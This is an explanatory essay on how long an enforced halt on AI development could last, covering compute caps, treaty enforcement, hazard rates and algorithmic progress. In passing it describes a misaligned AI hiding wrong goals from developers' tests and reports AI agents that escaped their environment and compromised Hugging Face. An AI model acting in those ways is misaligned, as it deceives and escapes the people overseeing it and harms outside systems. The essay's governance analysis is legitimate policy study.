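# How long could a halt on AI development enforced by a leading AI actor hold?

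## What is a halt enforced by a leading AI actor?

A halt on AI development is an enforced stop to building AI systems above a set level of capability. Existing systems may stay in use. The leader is the company, state or coalition that is ahead in AI and can impose a halt on itself, and perhaps on others, through its AI capability or its power over the chips that AI depends on. Its lead is the time the next actor would need to reach the leader's present capability.

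Instead of halting, a leader could use its lead to race on towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, or slow down a little and hope for a quick solution to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Many who favour a halt do so because they distrust the quick solution. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of AI development, argued in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that three months is nowhere near enough time to solve alignment. A capable AI system with the wrong goals might hide them until hiding no longer mattered, so developers could not simply test for the fault and patch it. They might have to restart training several times on the way to superintelligence.

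In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, call it a gamble to rely on AI systems to do alignment research quickly. They worry that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones bring the danger forward. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, is more hopeful about such research. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats it as the main use for the time gained through restraint. The disagreement affects what a halt has to allow, since a halt that permits experiments on advanced AI is harder to police than one that forbids them.

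### Who stops whom

In a lone halt, the leader stops only itself. Carlsmith separates "burning a lead", where the leader slows down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", where it accepts that others will pass it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each made moves in this direction that bound only themselves. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped the commitment in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it reasoned that a company that slows down while its rivals press on may hand the lead to less responsible developers. Anthropic now plans to go beyond its basic safeguards only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead, though it added in April 2026 that it remains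 free to pause whenever it sees fit. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in 2026 after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

A state can also halt alone by stopping every company on its territory. Axios quotes the US Treasury's objection: "We can't pause", because "the Chinese won't pause".

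In an imposed halt, one leading AI actor compels the others to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, describes one route, in which a US national project races ahead and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. The United States would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, keep control of its own systems and turn a technical advantage into a decisive one. The MIRI researchers rate the risk of losing control of AI on this route as high. The leader may have to build much of the dangerous technology before it is strong enough to stop others from building it. In a smaller version that Kokotajlo describes, which his group calls Plan B, the United States slows its own work somewhat and sabotages China's to make the lead last longer.

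In a joint halt, the United States and China agree to stop and then persuade the rest of the world to stop too, using pressure where persuasion fails. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty takes this form. Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), also starts with a US-China deal, but it lets AI improve for some years before a pause and delays superintelligence to 2040.

Whether the two partners would have to be forced to keep the halt depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Carlsmith gives the example of a country that puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country is better off racing if its rival is racing, but if the rival has stopped, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Its government may well prefer to stay stopped, so a mutual halt between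 countries with these beliefs can last without enforcement. A government that sees no danger would race whatever its rival did, and only pressure would stop it.

In an AI-enforced halt, an AI system monitors compliance and may also punish violations, regardless of who set up the halt. Whether the halt lasts depends more on the system doing what its makers intended than on people continuing to want a halt.

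### Why a lone halt is short

If only the leader stops, a follower that keeps developing AI at its old pace catches up after a time equal to the lead. The leader can then either resume or fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a pause by the United States alone. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt on other countries, they expected the next closest actor to catch up, "likely in a couple of years".

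Both figures are rough. Scher and colleagues base them on a comparison of existing models by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, and they give no range. Other estimates of the lead are similar. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts a leading company's lead at two to nine months. A company that stops alone may have less time than its country would, since its nearest rival can be another company in the same country.

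The estimates also measure the time until somebody catches up with the leader, not the time until somebody builds superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take. If the leader alone halted for six months, it might therefore end up overtaken with superintelligence still years away, or with a rival already close to building it.

Followers might take longer to catch up than the lead implies. Kokotajlo thinks much of China's progress depends on American progress, through published ideas, leaks, probable espionage and distillation, which is the training of one model on another's outputs. If he is right, slowing the United States would also slow China. He offered the idea offhand while discussing a partial slowdown, in which American companies would put 20% of their computing power into research and training, down from perhaps half now. A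 full halt would leave less for others to copy, but Chinese laboratories would still have their own researchers and chips, and Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how many months the effect might add.

### What a halt restricts

Developers train a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting, step by step, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. These numbers are called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the computing capacity that specialised chips supply. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and compare stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

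Compute is the easiest of these things to control, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips and few firms can make them. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, from May 2026, notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC fabricates them on machines that only ASML makes. The draft uses that bottleneck to enforce a compute cap, a legal limit on the size of training runs and on the chips anyone may hold outside monitored sites.

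Under the draft treaty, states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors could monitor and pause them. Smaller runs would need no permission. States would also ban post-training, which is further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. These rules would have forbidden DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low because nobody knows what scale of training yields a dangerous system.

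A cap on training is hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are, so the draft allows no cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI likens such a cluster to the one at a well-funded university laboratory. The number fits the training limits fairly well. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. At half that speed, sixteen of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. Governments would look for existing chips by combining sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblower tips, and would track new chips from the factory.

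Limits on hardware would not fully stop AI progress, because better algorithms and data draw more capability from the same compute. Finke, who assumes a treaty with a similar training cap, writes that the cap would not by itself pause AI development. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on training methods that sharply raise the capability of general-purpose AI or cut the compute it needs, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways of spreading one training run over scattered machines. They think governments could enforce these restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If states or groups defied the rules, the coalition would start with export controls and sanctions, and the draft permits cyber or military attacks on a site as a last resort.

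A halt restricts inference less than training so that people can keep using today's AI. That works only while nobody has trained a catastrophically dangerous system. Once somebody has, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), inspectors would have to monitor what chips run as well as what they train, and governments would have to control even small clusters if those clusters could run the system. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI that can automate much of AI research, because running it could produce algorithms that make a hardware limit useless. They judged that their draft would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it in November 2025, but warned that later advances could weaken it.

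The thresholds would also work for a halt imposed by a single leader, because the chips and the arithmetic are the same. Inspection would be harder to adapt, because the draft relies on American and Chinese inspectors working on site with the consent of both governments. A lone enforcer would have to force a rival that had agreed to nothing to grant that access.

### When a halt has failed

A halt that ends because the danger has passed has succeeded. Finke distinguishes an agreement that achieves its purpose from one that a signatory leaves early. He surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Most had rules only for a state that wants to leave before the goal is met.

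A halt fails if prohibited development resumes, or a dangerous system becomes possible to build, before the halt achieves its purpose. The most obvious way for it to fail is for a state to withdraw openly. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other members may act to ensure that the departing state cannot pursue superintelligence. Finke assumes a weaker treaty and recommends four months' notice, because a country outside the treaty might build a large data centre in about that time and the signatories would want to be free to stay ahead of it.

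The end of a halt is harder to date when the halt loosens slowly, and observers could reasonably disagree about it by years. Officials may raise the cap in steps, grant exemptions or let inspections lapse while every government still says it supports the halt. Finke notes that a large enough increase in the training limit amounts to ending the agreement. He also expects companies with money at stake to try to meet whatever condition would relax the limit, regardless of what the condition was for.

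A covert programme that continues the prohibited work can end a halt without any public sign. The advantage of cheating may grow the longer a halt lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that if compute keeps growing while both sides comply with a US-China pause, a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner, even though the gap in capability has not changed.

A halt can also fail while the treaty is in force and every signatory complies with it. If training methods improve enough, somebody can build a dangerous system with a training run below the cap, using too few chips for any inspector to count. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the historical trend in algorithms continued.

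## How long do advocates want a halt to last, and how long do they expect it to?

Advocates of a halt on AI development ask for anything from a few years to a century. Those who ask for the longest halts think alignment is very hard, or say nobody can yet tell how hard it is.

### Reasons for wanting decades

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, want to delay superintelligence for as long as alignment takes, "potentially decades". They grant that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk compared with the current race, but think it might also be too short. Since nobody can say in advance how much time is enough, they want an agreement that could last for decades, even if world leaders later decide to end it sooner.

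Scher and colleagues would end the halt when certain conditions are met, rather than on a set date. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they took on, and experts would have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also suggest strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Even if alignment proved easy, they expect governments to want years to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power that advanced AI could cause.

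Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, are more specific about how to use the time. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Scientists usually learn by trial and error, but the first serious error with a superintelligence could leave nobody alive to correct it. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, written to accompany the book, they propose a halt to give biotechnology time to produce researchers far more intelligent than today's, who might get superintelligence right on the first try. They speak of "multiple decades" without giving an exact figure. They don't want a permanent halt, and they don't expect one to hold, because somebody would eventually find a much cheaper way to build AI or get around the ban.

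People who take cognitive enhancement seriously disagree about how long it would take. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, a researcher who is setting up an organisation to study it wrote that genetic engineering of embryos would quite likely work within a couple of decades, and that enhancing adults looks a lot harder. Children born that way would need another twenty years or more to grow up and train. A halt meant to last until they could do alignment research might therefore have to hold for about forty years, which is longer than most advocates say publicly. One of Plan A's authors doubted that the wait would be worthwhile, because plenty of very clever people already work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and cleverer ones might just race faster.

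Plan A's delay to 2040 is shorter, since superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030 in the scenario. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the timetable. Governments pause new training runs in 2029, then allow controlled progress until 2035, when AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field (the AI Futures Project calls this "top-expert-dominating AI"). They then pause again and let development resume around 2040. Only the two pauses are strictly halts, and together they last about six years.

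The Plan A team chose about a decade because it hopes AI will help with the research. In a July interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed. A halt that stops short of human-level AI gives up that help, so by his reasoning it would probably have to last more than ten years. The 2040 date is not firm either, because Plan A lets the second pause go on indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. However, the team thinks people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it for good, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

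*AI 2040* also describes Plan S, a full shutdown of frontier development, which it loosely defines as a halt of at least a few years and says might be better than Plan A. Some supporters want a much longer halt. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, spent months working on *AI 2040* and would still prefer either a version of Plan S that tries to gain over 25 years or a plan built on restricting the supply of compute. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion would be glad to wait a century. This person hopes that by 2126 the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are today, and could then restart AI development slowly and with less danger of a race.

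### Objections to a very long halt

Uncertainty about alignment shows that the world might need a halt of decades, not that it does. Scher and colleagues mostly argue for this weaker claim, but readers can easily come away with the stronger one, which leads to different policies. If alignment might take eight years or forty, governments should be able to sustain a halt for forty years and should also make sure that researchers could finish in eight. Besides time, researchers need money, compute for experiments, and models advanced enough to show the faults they are looking for. A strict halt gives them more time but less of some of these other resources.

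A temporary halt might also become permanent without anyone choosing that. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that turned into a phase-out. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on some recombinant-DNA experiments, but bans on human cloning have stayed in place for decades. An AI halt could easily persist as the cloning bans have. If the law required proof that a new system was safe, and a capable system could hide its faults, such proof might never be possible. The longer a halt lasted, the more unused chips and untried methods could accumulate. This overhang would make a restart more abrupt and give officials another reason to delay it.

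Cloning bans are a limited guide to how long an AI halt would last, because few people stand to gain much from cloning a human being, while a country that broke an AI halt might hope for enormous wealth and military power. Anyone who expects an AI halt to last as cloning bans have would need to explain why that temptation would not matter.

The longer a halt lasts, the more intrusive it becomes, because the equipment that inspectors have to watch gets smaller and more common. Advocates and critics both admit this. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that keeping humanity at its present level forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A but speaks only for himself in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), fears that stopping the technology altogether could require authoritarian measures or a general slowdown of economic progress.

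A halt does harm even if everybody obeys it. People whom AI-driven medicine might have saved die in the meantime, and the world remains exposed to other risks that AI could have reduced, such as Alexander's examples of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. As researchers make progress on alignment, the danger from building AI falls while the accumulated danger from everything else grows, and at some point another year of waiting does more harm than good. Suppose, for illustration, that one more year of research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, and that the same year carries a 0.2-point chance of some other catastrophe that AI would have prevented. By that comparison, waiting is worthwhile, but it stops being worthwhile if progress on alignment slows until a year of research lowers the chance by only 0.1 points. Alexander thinks this consideration alone allows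 for a halt of "decades and not centuries".

The other objections also seem to weigh heavily against an indefinite halt, but much less against one of twenty or thirty years with a known way to end it.

### How long the planners expect a halt to hold

Plan A gives the most useful published estimate, a roughly 48% chance that its proposed deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman uses this figure to argue against the plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Since the deal would start around 2030, the estimate implies slightly better than even odds that it would reach 2040 without serious impairment. Plan A accounts separately for the chance that a covert programme succeeds while the deal still stands, so the overall chance of failure is somewhat higher.

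The same authors are no more optimistic about a complete shutdown. Hamamoto quotes their judgement that even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". They prefer Plan A mainly because, if the halt is going to break anyway, they would rather have spent the time on alignment research with better AI systems.

The 48% figure assumes that the United States and China have already signed, which its authors think unlikely. According to Hamamoto, they put the chance of Plan A happening at all at 3–15%. Governments that did sign would probably fear AI more than today's governments do, which would help the deal survive, and the authors have presumably allowed for that. A government forced into a halt by a stronger rival, without sharing that fear, would look for a way out from the first day. But an imposed halt lasts until the leader loses interest or the power to enforce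 it, whether or not the weaker side consents. The estimate for a negotiated deal therefore can't simply be applied to an imposed halt, and it isn't obvious whether it should be raised or lowered.

Friedman thinks Plan A relies too much on inspection. Governments can use monitoring to learn whether a rival is cheating, but it doesn't give them a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Plan A would let Chinese companies catch up with American ones, which might make it attractive in Beijing and intolerable in Washington. An agreement that preserved the American lead would have the opposite problem. Friedman gives no figure of his own, but his argument suggests that the danger of collapse would remain high even with perfect inspections. It applies equally to MIRI's treaty.

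Alexander reaches a similar horizon by considering several dangers. The first is that the deal falls apart, as arms-control deals do. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran, by his count, barely lasted two years. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) notes that New START expired on 5 February 2026, and that the two countries might now increase their deployed arsenals for the first time in more than 35 years. Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for another year, but Donald Trump declined. These precedents differ in duration by a factor of ten or more, so they can't settle how long an AI deal would hold. The START treaties are encouraging, but the limits lasted that long only with a second treaty. Each side also kept an arsenal large enough to deter the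 other, whereas a country that keeps an AI halt has no such protection if its rival cheats.

His second danger is hidden compute. The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid a small share of its chips from inspectors, it would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. The third danger is cheaper technology, which he expects to make small, hidden training runs a pressing problem within a few decades. He therefore concludes that governments should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two.

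Habryka's estimate is more optimistic. In the AI Futures Project discussion, he suggests letting research on algorithms continue but severely restricting the supply of compute, which would also slow the research because researchers need compute for experiments. He thinks this alone would add 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds. He is estimating how long AI progress would take under tight compute limits, while the AI Futures Project's 48% concerns whether governments would keep to a deal, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A 30-year delay would also require the limits to last about that long. If they have even odds of failing within ten years, they would probably end before even the 15 years had passed.

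Scher and colleagues publish no probability. They write that they want the agreement to last as long as necessary, but that this "may not be practical", since a country outside it or a covert programme inside it might defeat it. They foresee world leaders having to decide whether a secret project has become so likely to succeed that they would do better to end the agreement and build superintelligence themselves, so a halt could end because governments expect it to, well before anyone has broken it.

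### From ten years to thirty

An estimate for ten years doesn't by itself give one for twenty or thirty. To get there, one has to assume something about the hazard rate, the chance per year that a halt still in force breaks down. The simplest assumption is that the rate never changes. The chance S(t) that a halt survives for t years is then

S(t) = exp(−ht),

where h is the hazard rate. Rounding the AI Futures Project's estimate to a 50% chance of surviving ten years, we need exp(−10h) = 0.5. This gives h = ln 2 / 10, or about 0.07, a risk of about 7% a year. Every further ten years halves the chance again, so the halt has a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and a 12.5% chance of lasting 30. It has about an 18% chance of reaching the 25 years that some supporters of Plan S regard as a minimum. Everything after the tenth year here is an extrapolation from a single estimate. The AI Futures Project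 didn't forecast it.

The same formula gives the hazard rate a halt would need to last a given time. For an even chance of lasting 30 years, a halt needs a hazard rate of 2.3% a year, a third of the rate the team's estimate implies. For a 90% chance, it needs a rate of about 0.35% a year, or an average of one breakdown every 285 years. Few international agreements between rivals could plausibly be that reliable.

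The hazard rates of independent dangers add up. If each of three dangers on its own would leave the halt an even chance of lasting 30 years, all three together leave it an even chance of lasting ten. Someone who considers political collapse, covert programmes and cheaper technology separately, and finds each tolerable, can therefore still be far too optimistic about how long the halt will last.

The rate is unlikely to stay constant. Cheaper technology would push it up, because each year more groups could break the halt with less equipment. Fear might also fade if ten years pass without a catastrophe, and voters and officials who never saw the original scare may wonder what the restrictions are for.

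Other factors would lower it. The first years may be the worst, while governments are still locating chips and quarrelling over inspections. Later, agencies gain experience, verification improves, and people get used to the rules. In *AI 2040*'s account of Plan S, AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as cloning is among biologists, and talented people gradually leave the field. Plan A also relies on new technology, such as reliable lie detectors, to expose covert programmes. It assumes that much of this technology will be developed with the help of better AI, which a strict halt would not have.

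One of the authors has put the risk of collapse or serious impairment at 35–40% within the first five years, with wide error bars. Combined with the 48% for ten years, this implies an annual risk of about 9% in the first five years and just under 4% in the next five. The two figures may reflect different people's judgements, so the fall could be an accident of comparing them, though it is also what one would expect if the early years are the hardest.

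The table shows how much depends on whether the rate rises or falls. In the rising case, the rate starts at 2% a year and climbs by one percentage point each year. In the falling case, it follows the two estimates just mentioned and then stays at the lower one.

| Hazard rate | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 7% a year | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
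| Rising from 2% a year | 50% | 9% | under 1% |
| Falling from 9% to just under 4% a year | 52% | 36% | 25% |

All three cases fit the published ten-year estimate about equally well, but at 30 years they differ by a factor of about forty. Anyone who wants a halt of several decades therefore has to argue about how the hazard rate changes over time, and the ten-year estimate is little help with that.

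Uncertainty about the hazard rate also makes a long halt more likely than the constant-rate formula implies. Suppose a halt is equally likely to be sturdy, with a hazard rate of 2% a year, or fragile, with a rate of 15%, and nobody can tell which at the start. It has a 52% chance of lasting ten years, 36% of lasting 20 and 28% of lasting 30. These figures are close to those for a falling hazard rate because fragile halts tend to break early, even though neither kind gets safer with age. About four in five of the halts still in force after ten years would be sturdy, so a government that had kept one going that long could reasonably trust it more than on the day it was signed, unless the technology needed to break it had become much cheaper.

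## How fast does the compute needed for a dangerous system fall?

The faster training methods improve, the sooner a cap on compute stops working. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, which includes better training data as well as better algorithms. If the compute needed to train a given model fell to a third each year, a model that takes 9,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years.

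### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Ideally, researchers would train models with the methods of many different years and compare how much compute each needed to reach the same score. That would be very expensive, so most instead estimate the fall in compute from existing models' release dates, test results and estimated training compute.

The usual starting point is a study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, comparing how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. To these results they fitted a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error falls as models and their training data grow. Slightly simplified, it is

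error = A / (N·e^(at))^α + B / (T·e^(bt))^β,

where N is the number of weights, T the amount of training text and t the time in years. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. The two exponential terms represent algorithmic progress. They let a model from a later year perform as if it were larger, and had seen more text, than it really was. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times T, so the sum a + b gives the rate at which better methods stretch a given amount of compute.

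On this measure, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall per year, usually rounded to threefold, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two- to sixfold.

The estimate has serious weaknesses. Methods improved as budgets grew, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that all laboratories in a given year are equally skilled. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI. The study also covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training,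 which has become much more important since 2023.

### Why newer estimates range from twofold to sixtyfold

Several newer estimates are close to the old one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, based on the length of software tasks AI agents can complete rather than how well models predict text. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates to get 2.5-fold, but notes that the published figures differ by a factor of ten.

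Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a higher rate, sixfold a year. They used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then estimated how far extra compute alone moves a model up that scale. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain most of the improvement, and the estimated rate is high. Only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data for this step. The estimate was four- or fivefold a year for two of them and twentyfold for the third. Allowing for error within each family, the range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

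The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that successively set the record for reaching that level with the least training compute. Required compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold, which is a good reason not to trust any one of them. Its final estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

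A simple comparison in MIRI's full post supports a high rate. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months apart. The newer model performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is a reduction of about 40-fold a year. A commenter on the post objected that some of the early record holders, such as xAI's Grok 3, had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so it was unsurprising that others soon matched them with less. Removing Grok 3 and one Llama model lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that these models didn't explain the result, but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests and newer models often use more compute to answer questions, which isn't included in training compute.

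Part of the gap between threefold and sixtyfold comes from the difference between typical developers and the best ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Progress shared across the field came to 7.5-fold over that period, or about 3.5-fold a year. But the compute needed for the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold, or about 7-fold a year over roughly two years. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 90-fold a year. A halt has to withstand the most efficient violator, so the average for the field is too optimistic.

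Another part of the gap comes from distillation, because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But distillation can't make a model more capable than the best teacher available. If nobody has built a dangerous system when a halt begins, violators have no dangerous teacher to distill, and the lower rates are probably a better guide to how soon they could build the first such system. The higher rates become relevant if the leader builds one before it halts and others can query it or steal it. They are also relevant to any capability that a 10^24 FLOP cap is meant to block but existing models already have.

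The size of the training run matters too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with older and newer methods to find the sources of past gains in efficiency. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half the compute. Switching from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, saved much more, and the advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that efficiency had risen about 2.1-fold a year since 2012, mostly because of the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, they thought the gain might have been only 20-fold in ten years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

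If that pattern holds, a violator with little compute benefits less from new methods than a frontier laboratory does. The evidence for the pattern is thin, because the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions concern runs ten thousand or more times larger. Epoch AI takes the effect seriously but suspects that better data also explains much of the measured progress. The best guess in its essay, including post-training, is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The author says these numbers might change from day to day.

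The data behind nearly all these estimates stop in 2025 or earlier, so the estimates would miss any acceleration since then. Threefold is a reasonable figure for a first calculation, but anyone planning a halt should check whether the plan would still work if the figure were tenfold.

### How long a fixed limit holds

Suppose a dangerous system would take D FLOP to train with today's methods, a violator can use C FLOP, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the system needs D/g^t. The limit fails when this equals C, which happens after

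t = log(D/C) / log(g) years.

A government would have to keep lowering a compute cap to keep it equally strict. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, in a decade, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would finish a run of that size in about twelve hours, so inspectors could hardly enforce such a cap by looking for large clusters.

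This example probably exaggerates the problem. It assumes that gains carry over in full to ever smaller runs, and Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that their results gave no compelling evidence for that. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the cap would have to drop to 10^14 FLOP after ten years, which the same chip could perform in a quarter of a second. It is not credible that so little compute could produce a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP, so the high rates can't continue at every scale for ten years.

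A violator with sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored sites, could get about 2 × 10^23 FLOP by running them for a year at 40% of peak speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is 2,500 times as much. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, that gap would close in about seven years.

The draft's other limits fail at different times. After 5.7 years, a developer could train the same system with 10^24 FLOP, in a run that inspectors had approved and were watching. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to recognise the danger and refuse permission, or lower the cap first. After about ten years, the system would need only 10^22 FLOP, and a developer could train it without asking permission.

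All of this depends on D, which nobody knows. The table gives the number of years before sixteen H100s could train a dangerous system in one year. The rates are roughly those of Gundlach and colleagues, the 2024 study, Epoch AI's essay and MIRI's post.

| Compute needed today (FLOP) | 2.1-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
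| 10^28 | 14.6 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 10^30 | 20.8 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

If the compute needed falls threefold a year, each factor of ten in D adds only about two years to a halt. Someone who thinks a dangerous system needs a thousand times more compute than others think should therefore expect a halt to last only about six years longer. The rate of decline matters more, since going from threefold to tenfold a year cuts every figure by more than half.

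By the same formula, having ten times as many chips brings the violator's date forward by about two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year. If violators learn to spread one training run over many small clusters, C becomes the total across all of them, and limiting the size of each cluster gives less protection. *The Closing Window* suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for the data traffic that such a run would produce, though a skilled group might disguise that traffic.

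D might also have no finite value, because today's methods might be unable to produce a dangerous system at any scale. In that case, gradual efficiency gains wouldn't threaten a halt until somebody invented a different method. Or D might be less than the compute companies have already used in a single run, if some existing models need only better post-training to become dangerous. A government can't determine from the table which of these situations it is in.

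### What a training limit leaves out

Chips also improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the yearly gain from better hardware at about 1.5-fold, alongside threefold from algorithms and 2.5-fold from rising investment. A limit set in FLOP or H100-equivalents already accounts for faster chips, since one new chip may count as several H100s, but a limit set in dollars or kilowatts doesn't. A violator with a fixed budget gains about 4.5-fold a year from chips and algorithms together, which shortens the seven years in the example to about five.

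Better hardware also makes small clusters harder to notice, even when the legal limit is adjusted for hardware gains. After ten years of 1.5-fold annual gains, the capacity of a $500,000 cluster of sixteen H100s would cost less than $9,000 and presumably use much less electricity, so sales records and power bills would reveal less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes from the two trends that inspectors must either watch a large amount of compute from the start or keep expanding what they watch.

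MIRI's draft limits post-training, but a violator may still fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. D in the formula is then only the additional compute it needs. If a violator could make an available model dangerous with 1% of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the example, sixteen H100s would be enough after about three years instead of seven. Epoch AI lists estimates that individual post-training techniques improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 30 times would.

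Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. Early reasoning models do this, and they gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. With the training compute needed falling threefold a year, a gain of that size means a training limit stops working about two years sooner. If a model becomes dangerous only after an enormous amount of such work, though, its owner may need a large cluster that inspectors already monitor.

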